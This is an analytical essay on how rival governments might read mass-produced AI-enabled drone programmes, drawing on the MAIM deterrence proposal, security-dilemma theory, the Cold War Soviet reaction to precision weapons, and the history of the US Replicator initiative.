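# Mass-produced AI drones: ordinary military competition or a bid for decisive superiority?

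## The question, and what a reader needs to know first

In August 2023 the United States set out to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years, under a programme called Replicator. Ukraine, at war with Russia, made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones, and China's armed forces can draw on that industrial base.

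Engineers in all three countries, and in Russia, are also writing software that takes over part of the pilot's work. A rival government might see these programmes as ordinary competition in conventional arms, a threat to its position in one region, or the start of an attempt to gain decisive military superiority through AI. Decisive superiority means the ability to defeat a rival's forces, or neutralise its nuclear deterrent, so completely that the rival must accept terms.

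One well-known proposal for keeping the peace while states develop very powerful AI would have them threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance but allow ordinary arms competition. This would require governments to tell the two apart, which is hard to do with cheap drones that have AI on board.

### Kinds of drone

The weapon most associated with the war in Ukraine is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft whose pilot watches video from its camera and usually crashes it into the target. A one-way attack drone is larger and flies much further, often hundreds of kilometres, to explode at a target its operators chose before launch. The Iranian Shahed-136 is the best-known example. Loitering munitions circle over an area until an operator picks a target.

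American officials count more broadly. Kelley Sayler's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, lists an underwater vehicle and a drone that hunts other drones among the systems reportedly chosen for Replicator. An American total of "systems" and a Ukrainian total of drones therefore cover different things.

Sayler's briefing also explains the word "attritable", which appears in nearly every American document on the subject. An attritable system is cheap enough that a commander accepts a higher risk of losing it. Some attritable drones, such as scouts, may return from many missions, while one-way attack drones are used only once. The Pentagon wanted such systems for several reasons. Spreading combat power over many cheap machines reduces reliance on a few expensive ones and makes the force harder for an enemy to target. It also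 improves the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the weapon cost the attacker. If a defender fires a $3 million interceptor missile at a $30,000 drone, the ratio is 100, so the defender spends far more than the attacker even when the missile hits.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses "precise mass" to mean large numbers of low-cost, accurate weapons. For decades, armed forces mostly had to choose between a few expensive, accurate weapons and many cheap, inaccurate ones. Horowitz and Joshua Schwartz argued in War on the Rocks in December 2024 that this choice was no longer necessary, and that even weak actors had noticed. Their example was the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, who used Iranian drone technology against Red Sea shipping and cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. By 2026, Horowitz and Kahn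 expected precise mass to become a regular feature of war, as they wrote in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*. If a militia can have precise mass, then having it is not, by itself, good evidence that a country or group is trying to dominate the world through AI.

### Number, accuracy and autonomy

Current weapons often have only one or two of the three properties that people associate with "AI drones". Much of the alarm about these drones comes from treating the three properties as one.

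We can learn very little about AI from Ukraine's total of 2.2 million drones, because most drones in that war have a human pilot. Drones can also be accurate without AI. An FPV drone hits a moving vehicle because a skilled person steers it there, and a Shahed can reach fixed coordinates by navigation alone, without being able to recognise what is there.

A drone is autonomous to the degree that it operates without a person. With terminal guidance, a modest form of autonomy, the pilot chooses a target and onboard software steers the drone over the last stretch without a radio link. *The Tragedy of Productivity* cites reporting that by late 2025 some Ukrainian drones, once locked on, could pursue and strike a target with no further human help, and that drone makers on both sides were experimenting with systems that recognise targets on their own. Both armies have a reason to want this kind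 of autonomy, because a drone that needs no radio link in its final seconds is hard to jam then.

A swarm is more demanding, because its drones must coordinate with one another. A thousand FPV drones flown by a thousand pilots would be a large attack but not a swarm. Sayler judged in January 2026 that swarming would probably need further advances in AI, networked communications or both. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes on autonomous weapons, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that a shift to swarming warfare was likely "over the next several decades". A rival who infers swarms from the number of drones is assuming both that the drones are autonomous and that they can coordinate.

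### Mutual assured AI malfunction

These distinctions matter because of a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, set it out in March 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

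*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning for critics. A state with sole control of superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, but they could act before it gained that control, because frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot data centres that are difficult to put underground. They could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks to strikes on the data centres themselves. A government that expects such attacks should hold back, or at least choose a less alarming route.

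Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before one, when a project begins to look dangerous. How a project looks from outside therefore matters a great deal. The wording of the proposal changed on this point. In the March 2025 text of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". By April, the sentence referred to threatening to sabotage destabilising ones. Almost any military AI project competes with another, but far fewer are destabilising, and a programme of cheap drones might or might not be.

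Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. The third, called competitiveness, advises states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, including drones. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists drone design among the "tame technical subproblems", which are difficult but likely to be solvable with effort. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a long and often sceptical review, thought the military suggestions should be "entirely uncontroversial", and complained only that America was not doing a great job of designing or producing drones.

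### Where the advice pulls in two directions

Drones also appear elsewhere in this literature, when Hendrycks and Khoja list them among the "superweapons" that superintelligence might bring. Their list includes next-generation drones, missile defences and destructive cyberweapons, and Mowshowitz names advanced drone swarms in the same role. A state is therefore advised to build AI weapons, including drones, as a matter of ordinary prudence, and to consider sabotage when a rival seems about to gain overwhelming power, one form of which would be better drones. The two pieces of advice are consistent in principle, but a rival sees the factory and the test range and has to guess at the rest.

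The best-known critics focus on the general problem of where to draw the line rather than on the drone advice itself. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress comes in small steps, none large enough to justify a war. Military drones also improve in small steps, with better cameras followed by terminal guidance, target recognition and then some coordination. David Abecassis made a related complaint about unclear red lines that nobody can monitor in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Jason Ross Arnold described the opposite error in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). In his example, the American government sees China stockpiling advanced chips for what is actually a national cloud computing service, concludes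 that China is surging towards superintelligence, and prepares sabotage. A drone programme could be misread in the same way.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says MAIM can work only if governments already believe in it, meaning each must think that others regard AI development beyond some point as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. A government without that belief would not see its own drone build-up as provocative, and might be badly surprised by the response.

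Hendrycks and Khoja answer much of this by arguing that the ability to invent and field new superweapons faster than everyone else matters more than any particular superweapon. They therefore most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves rather than helping human researchers. A comment supporting the paper, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, adds that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's. Automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a vast gap, so attempting it counts as a "bid for dominance" when other development may not. Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no one has tested the threat by taking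 down the American power grid.

On this account, a factory making a million piloted drones is no reason for sabotage, and presumably neither is one making a million drones with terminal guidance. Hendrycks and Khoja's line is clear and sensible, but the general staffs in Beijing and Moscow need not draw it in the same place. It is also hard to apply, because if a rival's drones suddenly become much better, an observer must find out whether ordinary engineers or an automated laboratory improved them.

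A different objection is that the line is in the wrong place altogether. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a small specialised model that makes a loitering munition more lethal, or lets cheap drones share targets, can have more strategic effect than a far more powerful general model. Governments that watch only for enormous training runs would miss the AI that changes the military balance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the general model in it has only benign uses. Still, a rival could come to fear drones running small models even if there were no superintelligence project.

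Some critics have proposed alternatives to relying on the threat of sabotage. Michael Mazarr and Karl Mueller, two of the three analysts who wrote an early critique for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US military, have each since worked on one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt, so that the country has less reason to race. Misreading a drone programme would presumably do less damage under either strategy, because neither makes sabotage the expected response to an alarming project.

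### Three readings and their signs

A rival's expensive or risky actions are better evidence than its public statements of whether it sees a drone programme as ordinary military competition or a bid for decisive superiority. Public statements help, but governments exaggerate threats to win budgets and play them down to look strong.

A government that sees these drones as ordinary competition will mostly respond by buying its own drones, jammers and interceptors through its normal budget. Scharre leans towards this reading of the whole US–China contest in military AI. He calls it an "adoption competition", a test of which armed forces can put the technology to use, and notes that AI takes only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because attritable weapons are meant to be inexpensive.

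A theatre threat is a capability that could decide one regional conflict, such as a war over Taiwan, without giving its owner general dominance. The sign of such a threat is that the rival hardens air bases, moves air defences and rewrites war plans in that region, but leaves the rest of its forces much as they were. Replicator is easy to read as a theatre threat, because Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said its purpose was to help overcome the Chinese military's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces".

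A rival that fears a bid for decisive superiority has to worry about its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe such superiority as a condition in which even nuclear-armed states could not mount significant resistance. They doubt that AI will produce it, because adversaries could probably harden their nuclear systems in time. A change in the rival's nuclear forces, such as dispersing missiles or putting them on higher alert, would be a sign of this fear if officials or military writers tied it to the drones. Sabotage of the AI projects behind the drones would be a clearer sign.

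These signs don't separate the readings cleanly. Buying interceptors fits every reading, so it points to ordinary competition only when a state does nothing more drastic as well. States also change their nuclear forces for reasons unrelated to drones, so it matters whether a government names drones as the reason. And one government can hold two readings at once, fearing American drones near Taiwan while regarding Ukraine's as a problem for other countries.

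### Planned, contracted, produced, delivered, used

A drone figure can refer to any of these stages, and the numbers differ widely between them. Replicator was meant to field thousands of systems by August 2025, but the Congressional Research Service cites a former defence official who put the number fielded by then in the hundreds. For Ukraine, *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives 2.2 million drones produced in 2024 and a forecast of more than 4.5 million for 2025, which could be mistaken for actual production.

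A country's production rate is also a poor measure of how many drones it has in reserve. An army that makes 200,000 drones a month and loses nearly as many has no large reserve for a surprise attack, while a country at peace can make far fewer and stockpile them for years. The size of a stockpile is also a limited guide to military strength. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, cheap precise weapons add combat power only if an army can field, replace and adapt them quickly as conditions change.

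For a rival, though, the early stages may matter most. Announcements and budget requests are public long before there is hardware to count, and defence planners need years to respond, so they can't wait for deliveries. The Pentagon released little about Replicator's systems, and Hicks said it would reveal details "at a time and place and manner of our choosing". Foreign analysts relying on the public record therefore knew only that thousands of systems had been promised, and two years passed before anyone mentioned that the actual number was in the hundreds.

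## Theory: when a weapons build-up alarms a rival

Governments usually have to guess a rival's intentions from its weapons. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), explained how such guesses can produce hostility even between states that want only to keep what they have. Many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that large could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. British leaders often overlooked this threat to Germany while worrying about what a German fleet might do to them.

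The dilemma is sharper for a state that might not survive a surprise attack, because it may have to act before the evidence is clear. A more secure state need not react to every ambiguous sign. Geography alone can make a drone programme frightening to one government and of little interest to another. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and took a relaxed view of upheavals on the Continent, while Austria was surrounded by strong powers and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' affairs. Taiwan today is closer to Austria's position, and the United States to Britain's.

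### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma also depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether weapons for attacking look different from weapons for defending.

The offence-defence balance has two parts. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. This mostly affects arms races. If defence is cheaper, each build-up provokes a smaller one in reply and the race dies down. The second is whether a state gains an advantage by striking first with its existing forces. This matters most in a crisis, when a government that doesn't want war may start one because it expects the other side to attack.

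Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance by comparing what an attacker must spend to take territory with what the defender's forces cost. The cost-exchange ratio is a narrower measure, so it doesn't settle the cost side of the balance. A thousand cheap drones might use up a defender's expensive interceptors, but they can only help an army occupy a village.

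People have long disputed whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that it depends on which end of the weapon you are looking at. Jervis conceded that the distinction is often impossible to draw but thought that some features help. Forts can't be used to invade. Short range suggests defence, because defence essentially means keeping the enemy out of one's own territory. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive.

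The two variables give four cases, shown here with the kind of drone that seems to fit each best.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | The most dangerous case. Arms races are likely, and both sides are tempted to strike first. Example: hidden long-range drones that could destroy aircraft or missiles on the ground. | The dilemma is milder, because both sides can be fairly secure with similar forces. Example: FPV drones along a land front. |
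| Weapons look different | Aggression is possible, but peaceful states get some warning. Example: long-range drones whose production and deployment are visible. | The safest case. States can protect themselves without threatening anyone. Example: interceptor drones, or short-range drones tied to a coast. |

### Short-range drones and long-range drones

Short-range drones can easily be seen as defensive, because an invading army has to cross open ground or water, where cheap and accurate drones can destroy its vehicles and boats. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, so a drone launched from Taiwan with a range of 40 kilometres could hit a landing craft off the island's beaches but not reach the Chinese mainland. Judged by range, such a drone is little more threatening than a coastal gun.

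A similar argument followed the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, when analysts reported that $20,000 missiles could destroy half-million-dollar tanks and concluded that defence was dominant again. Further study of the war undermined that conclusion, and Jervis declined to give a verdict. Videos of FPV drones destroying tanks in Ukraine probably warrant the same caution about generalising.

The same war exposed a weakness in the test of range. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, even though such missiles seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Short-range drones can likewise advance with the troops. They can also be carried close to a distant target, so their own range reveals little about where they can strike. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes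 how two American fighter jets released a swarm of tiny Perdix drones in flight. In 2025, Ukraine launched small drones from trucks near Russian bomber bases.

Long-range drones look more plainly offensive because they reach deep into a rival's territory and do the most damage in a surprise attack. But Jervis argued that a peaceful state might also want offensive weapons, because defence may cost too much, or because the state may need to retake lost land or keep a promise to help an ally. Ukraine has lost land and the United States has allies in Asia, so their long-range drones are poor evidence of aggressive aims, though a rival would be foolish to ignore what the drones can do.

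Cheap drones have a mixed effect on the temptation to strike first. An army can scatter them among thousands of sheds and shipping containers, where an enemy would struggle to destroy them, so their owner has little need to use them early. The aircraft and ships they threaten are often much easier to hit in their bases. In a crisis, the owner of those aircraft might want to launch them, or attack with them, before the drones arrive.

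Taiwan is a harder problem because Jervis's reassuring cases involve states that accept the existing borders, and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China. Even drones that can only sink an invasion fleet threaten the option of taking Taiwan by force, which the Chinese government insists on keeping. Washington sees these drones as the safest case in the table, but to Beijing they look like foreign help in making the separation permanent. Changing their range or warheads will not remove that disagreement.

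Some theorists also doubt that a greater advantage for attackers is always more dangerous. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence is strong, because they need few arms to keep the peace. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that do break out are large. A very strong offensive advantage makes war likely but also shorter and less damaging. If drones have moved land warfare from strong defence towards the middle of that range, they have brought it closer to the model's worst case, even if they haven't made conquest easy.

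### What a state could do to show limited aims

A government that builds drones for defence would like its rivals to know it, but saying so achieves little, because an aggressor would say the same. According to the theory developed by the political scientists Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, a signal is persuasive when an aggressor would have to give up more to send it than a state with limited aims would, so that only the state with limited aims is willing to send it. For example, a government that only wants to hold its coast gives up little by not buying drones that can reach the enemy's capital, while one that is planning a conquest might have to give up the plan.

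Several features of a drone programme could work in this way. A state could buy short-range drones and keep their launchers in fixed coastal positions, or spend heavily on interceptors that are useless against ground targets. It could also refuse to develop drones for hunting missile launchers or submarines. This matters because, as Jervis pointed out, nuclear weapons reverse the usual meaning of defence. When peace depends on each side's ability to retaliate, a weapon that protects one side's cities by destroying the other side's missiles is offensive. He suggested that a peaceful state could do without anti-submarine weapons but would still want to research them to find out whether its own submarines were safe. It would have the same reason to research underwater drones.

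The number of weapons a state builds is a weaker signal of its intentions. In January 1939 Mussolini told Neville Chamberlain that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack, and asked what it wanted more arms for. Inferring aggression from excess weapons requires some idea of how many are enough for defence, which nobody has for attritable drones. Ukraine makes millions a year for a war fought mostly on its own soil, so a Chinese or American stockpile of a million could be meant for conquest or could be a few months' supply for a defensive war.

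Because drones are cheap, restraint is also easy to reverse. Jervis expected peaceful states to get warning of an attack because offensive weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. That is true of a bomber fleet, but a country with a large civilian drone industry might switch to building longer-range models within months, so its rivals have less reason to feel reassured that it has not yet done so.

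Software is even harder for a rival to check. Altmann and Sauer observe that a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may look identical from outside, and the only difference may be a box that an operator ticks on a screen. No state would let foreigners inspect its weapons software, and a state that did could change the software back minutes later. Altmann and Sauer propose "glass boxes", recorders that would store sensor data and operators' commands so that investigators could later check whether a person had chosen the target. These might help to enforce a treaty after an incident, but they could not reassure a rival during a crisis.

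The secrecy also has an innocent explanation. Whether a government means to attack or to defend, revealing how its drones recognise a tank would help its enemies disguise their tanks. Both kinds of government would therefore keep the software secret, so a rival can't learn from the secrecy which kind it is facing. Theorists disagree even about visible choices. Blagden (2021) explains in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* that defensive realists think a state's military posture can reveal its intentions, while offensive realists think aggressors have too much reason to conceal theirs. For drones, the defensive realists have a reasonable case about range, basing and the choice of targets, but almost none about autonomy.

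### When more weapons favour attack, and then defence

Jervis treated the offence-defence balance mainly as a product of technology and geography. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance also changes with how much both sides spend, even if the weapons stay the same.

Their simplest model describes a ground invasion in which the attacker could break through at any of several points along the front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker packs as much force as will fit into a few points. Because defenders have cover, the attacker needs a local advantage of, say, two to one.

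When two sides build up equally, the added force can help the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose there are ten points to defend, and each side can usefully fight with at most one unit of force at each. The defender spreads its force evenly, the attacker concentrates on as few points as possible, and defenders destroy twice their own strength. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit. The defenders destroy 0.2 units, and 0.8 get through. With two or three units per side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through. With five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point, enough to stop a full unit.

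Garfinkel and Dafoe identify conditions that together produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it, and a defender with enough money must be able to cover every point. Lower spending must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. The attack must achieve something if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors miss and get in each other's way, and because in a standard model doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number of attacking missiles that hit.

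Defensive drones might do better because they could hover around a ship, coordinate, and deal with several attackers one after another. A large enough swarm might then fill the air around the ship. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this outcome "plausible but far from certain". It depends on drones being the main defence against other drones, and would matter less if defenders relied mainly on guns.

The more places there are to defend, the larger both forces must be before attacks stop breaking through. In the invasion example, doubling the front from ten points to twenty would double the number of units each side needed, from five to ten. By the same logic, two countries with growing drone forces might be able to protect a few air bases long before they could protect every refinery, power station and barracks. Drones may also make the shift towards defence come sooner, because the attacker in the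 model relies on surprise. The Allies achieved surprise in Normandy by deceiving the Germans about where they would land, which would be much harder under constant watch by scout drones.

This is little comfort to a government watching a rival's programme, because the defender recovers in the model only if it keeps up. Nobody knows how many drones it would take to reach the turning point, so a cautious planner will assume that it is far away and treat each new factory as a gain for the attacker.

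### Speed, accidents and nuclear forces

Autonomy could also make crises more dangerous by leaving people too little time to correct a mistake. Altmann and Sauer imagine two hostile swarms close together during a crisis. Each must react to an attack within a fraction of a second, and one swarm's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. No one could predict how the swarms would respond to each other, because their owners could not have tested them together. Something similar happened on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, when fast trading programs helped cause a sudden crash. Automatic rules stopped the fall by suspending trading, but no authority could suspend a battle between two states. False alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War ended safely because people had between ten minutes and several hours to check them.

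Deliberate attacks could also become more tempting. Autonomous drones don't put their owner's soldiers at risk, can be cheap, and are hard to stop in a swarm. Altmann and Sauer admit that none of these advantages would be radically new by itself, but they think that together they give a government a strong incentive to attack first. They also expect the technology to spread quickly, because it builds on civilian products and spies can copy the software.

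Horowitz made a related argument in a 2019 article. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, lists faster operations and less human control as the two features he thought mattered. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, reports on a seminar where he said that fighting at machine speed can bring victory or defeat sooner. Fear of a quick defeat might make leaders more careful about starting a war, or it might persuade them to start one before the other side does.

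The first reply to these worries is that armed forces want their weapons to work and leaders dislike losing control of them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects that many of the alarming scenarios require governments to ignore both motives. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) says that machine speed and excessive trust in machines could cause unintended escalation, but that well-used automation could reduce accidents and give decision-makers more time to think.

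The accident argument is weak for the drones now in service. Terminal guidance begins after a person has chosen the target, so it can't set off an exchange of fire between two machines. The argument does apply to swarms that may open fire by themselves, so it is a good reason to worry about where the technology is going, but not about how many FPV drones a country makes.

The threat to nuclear forces is more serious because it directly affects whether a rival fears decisive superiority. A nuclear power that relies on truck-mounted missiles protects them by moving them. Horowitz describes how drones could watch those trucks continuously while algorithms combine the drones' reports with other intelligence almost in real time. Altmann and Sauer add that small drones could attack the antennas, sensors and air intakes on which nuclear forces depend. The ability to attempt such a strike would make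 a rival nervous even if the attacker had little faith that it would work. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) argue more generally that non-nuclear technologies may achieve effects that once required nuclear weapons, which creates a reason to strike first. They also expect that states may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, but say it is not yet clear how.

Horowitz replies that an attacker would have to locate all of the launchers at the same time, across a large country that was trying to hide them, send their positions to its weapons, and hit the launchers before they drove away. A few surviving missiles could destroy several cities. Submarines are even harder targets, because underwater drones have little power, can't communicate easily, and would have to be very numerous. These seem good reasons to doubt that cheap drones could disarm Russia or the United States. They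 are less reassuring to a country with a small arsenal, or to one that parks its bombers in the open.

Horowitz treats a state's confidence that it could retaliate as the decisive factor. The more confident it is, the less likely it should be to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. He acknowledges that there is almost no evidence either way, because armed forces have barely begun to use modern AI in this area. He also expects people to overrate new technologies at first and to trust them too little later. A government reacts to what it believes a rival's drones can do, so leaders who overestimate them could fear they are losing their nuclear deterrent while it is still safe.

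### The Soviet reaction to precision weapons

The closest precedent comes from the last years of the Cold War. Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on successive waves of troops, with the first opening gaps in NATO's line for later ones to move through. NATO had fewer conventional forces, and its threat to use nuclear weapons first had become hard to believe. From the mid-1970s, the United States worked on a technical solution in which airborne radars would find the later waves far behind the front, computers would process the information, and guided weapons would destroy the tanks before they arrived. NATO's version in the 1980s was called follow-on forces attack, or FOFA.

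Soviet officers took these programmes seriously. They called a system that joined sensors, computers and guided missiles a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote that the new technology could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, bringing them "closer, so to speak, to weapons of mass destruction" (quoted by CSBA, an American defence think tank). His list of the new weapons included remotely piloted aircraft, according to *The Fab visualizations*, a secondary account. Soviet theorists thought these weapons would revolutionise warfare, whereas American officials tended to see them as separate weapons with particular uses.

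The Soviet Union had two fears. The practical one was that its plan for winning in Europe would collapse if NATO could destroy the later waves of Soviet forces. The other was that conventional weapons might soon do what had previously required nuclear ones. A side with better electronics could then win without using nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was behind in electronics.

The Soviet Union responded mostly to the practical fear. *Soviet Responses to FOFA*, a chapter of a 1987 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a propaganda campaign at home and abroad that tried to exploit Western disagreements about the plan. Soviet officers also studied the American systems in their professional journals, looked for countermeasures, and worked on automating their own command networks to find and strike targets faster. The Soviet Union did not attack the laboratories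 or factories behind the American programmes.

Jervis's theory explains much of this. NATO was outnumbered and said it wanted the weapons for defence, but the weapons could reach deep into Eastern Europe, and Moscow could not be sure that NATO would use them only after a Soviet attack. Secure nuclear arsenals help explain why Moscow's alarm led to study and spending instead of a first strike. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads, many of them on submarines, so guided anti-tank weapons did not remove its ability to retaliate.

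The theory is less helpful in Ogarkov's case. He was warning of a foreign danger but also arguing at home for modernisation. He may have compared conventional weapons with weapons of mass destruction partly to win that argument, and he lost his post as chief of staff in September 1984. The effect of conventional weapons on Soviet nuclear fears is also hard to isolate, because the United States began deploying nuclear Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. The Soviet armed forces' actions suggest that they saw a grave threat to their prospects in a European war, although Ogarkov's words alone might suggest that Moscow expected to lose its deterrent.

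Several differences limit the lesson for drones. The American systems of the 1980s were expensive, relatively few, and dependent on large radar aircraft that an enemy could try to shoot down. Cheap drones are valuable because they are numerous, and an army can lose thousands and keep fighting. The Soviet Union was clearly behind in the technology it was reacting to, whereas China has a huge drone industry and need not fear that only America will have drones. Ogarkov was writing about weapons that nobody had yet used together in a major war. Today's general staffs can study years of fighting in Ukraine, which should make wild overestimates less likely, at least for the piloted drones used in most of that fighting.

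The modern case is worse in one respect, because even photographs of every drone in a warehouse would not show a rival whether the software can pick its own targets. Soviet analysts, by contrast, could learn a good deal about an American radar aircraft from its size, antenna and flights.

### When each reading should be expected

Rivals should see a drone programme as ordinary competition when they can match or counter it at a similar cost, when most of the drones have short ranges, and when falling behind for a year or two would not be fatal. Two large states with secure nuclear forces and no border dispute, for example, would have little reason to care if the other made millions of FPV drones.

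The rival is more likely to see the drones as a theatre threat when the place at stake is small or close to the rival, and when the two sides disagree about who has a right to it. Even defensive drones may alarm the rival because they would be so good at stopping an attack, as American weapons alarmed a Soviet army whose plans called for an advance. On this theory, the dispute over Taiwan should lead China to see the drones as a theatre threat almost regardless of what Washington says about its intentions.

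A rival will fear decisive superiority only if it believes that the drones, or other weapons using the same AI, could find and destroy its nuclear forces or cut them off from its leaders. It must also doubt that it could catch up or protect those forces in time. Secrecy about software makes both beliefs harder to correct. Large numbers of short-range drones should not be enough to cause this fear, but a much smaller force built to track mobile missiles or submarines might be. A government with a few vulnerable nuclear weapons should become afraid sooner than one with many submarines, and its fear could be mistaken.

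## American programme records: from Replicator to a $50 billion request

A Chinese or Russian analyst studying what the United States intends to do with cheap drones would probably begin with Replicator. Kathleen Hicks announced the programme on 28 August 2023, with the goal of fielding "multiple thousands in multiple domains" (air, land, sea and so on) within 18 to 24 months. American officials have since renamed it, moved it twice, and asked for about fifty times as much money. Many of the documents are public, but their figures mix promises, requests, orders and deliveries, and Replicator's designers deliberately left some things out.

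### How Replicator began

*Move Fast and Scale*, an insider account by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Aaron Sherman (2026), gives two motives for Replicator: China's armed forces were modernising quickly, and the Pentagon was slow to turn new technology into weapons that troops could use. Many promising systems never crossed the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and mass production.

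The plan to fix the bureaucracy came before the choice of drones. In June 2023 Hicks's innovation adviser, Joy Shanaberger, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders make one big bet and deliver on it quickly, to show the rest of the department that it could be done. The staff called the plan a "Trojan Horse" and later just "The Thing". Hicks then chose drones, partly because she had watched the armed services neglect them for years. Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight any war over Taiwan, had also put such weapons at the top of its list for faster development. The Chinese company DJI had almost cornered the market for small civilian drones, so a large military order might also revive American manufacturers.

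If this account is right, much of Replicator was an attempt to change how the Pentagon buys things. A foreign analyst in 2023 could hardly have known that, and would naturally have assumed that a programme announced as a response to China had no other purpose.

Hicks relied heavily on Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, to judge whether the goal was realistic. His belief in precise mass therefore shaped both the programme and the later debate about it, which matters when weighing his assessments of them.

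Replicator was expected to cost about $500 million in each of two years. Hicks publicly described this as about 0.5 per cent of the defence budget. That seems to be a slip, since $500 million is nearer 0.06 per cent of a budget of more than $800 billion. On either figure, the programme was very small for the attention it received.

The armed services proposed systems, the regional commands described their needs, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for working with commercial technology companies, coordinated the process. Confirming a military need and choosing a weapon to meet it usually takes the Pentagon one to two years, because each office waits for the previous one to finish. The Replicator team did these steps at the same time, and Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023, less than four months after her speech.

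Officials later confirmed a few of the choices. The Congressional Research Service lists the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, and Performance Drone Works' C-100. Hicks approved a second batch in the summer of 2024, including cheap long-range strike weapons, small drones for infantry companies, and software to help different machines work together. By November 2024 more than 30 companies had contracts, and three-quarters of them were not traditional defence contractors.

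### Announcing the aim and hiding the details

Hicks's team wrote much of the publicity before settling the programme. They used a method they credit to Amazon, in which a team first drafts the press release and answers to likely questions so that everyone agrees on what the product is for. They also worked with intelligence experts on wording that would have the right effect on China's armed forces and American allies. They saw "significant deterrence value" in announcing the general aim and deadline, and hoped the announcement would motivate industry, Congress and the Pentagon's own officials.

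They were much more careful with details. Hicks and Sherman feared Chinese and Russian espionage, and the team decided never to make some facts about Replicator public. It waited about five months after approving the first batch before naming any of the systems in it. During that time officials wrote rules on what was secret and checked the manufacturers' defences against hackers.

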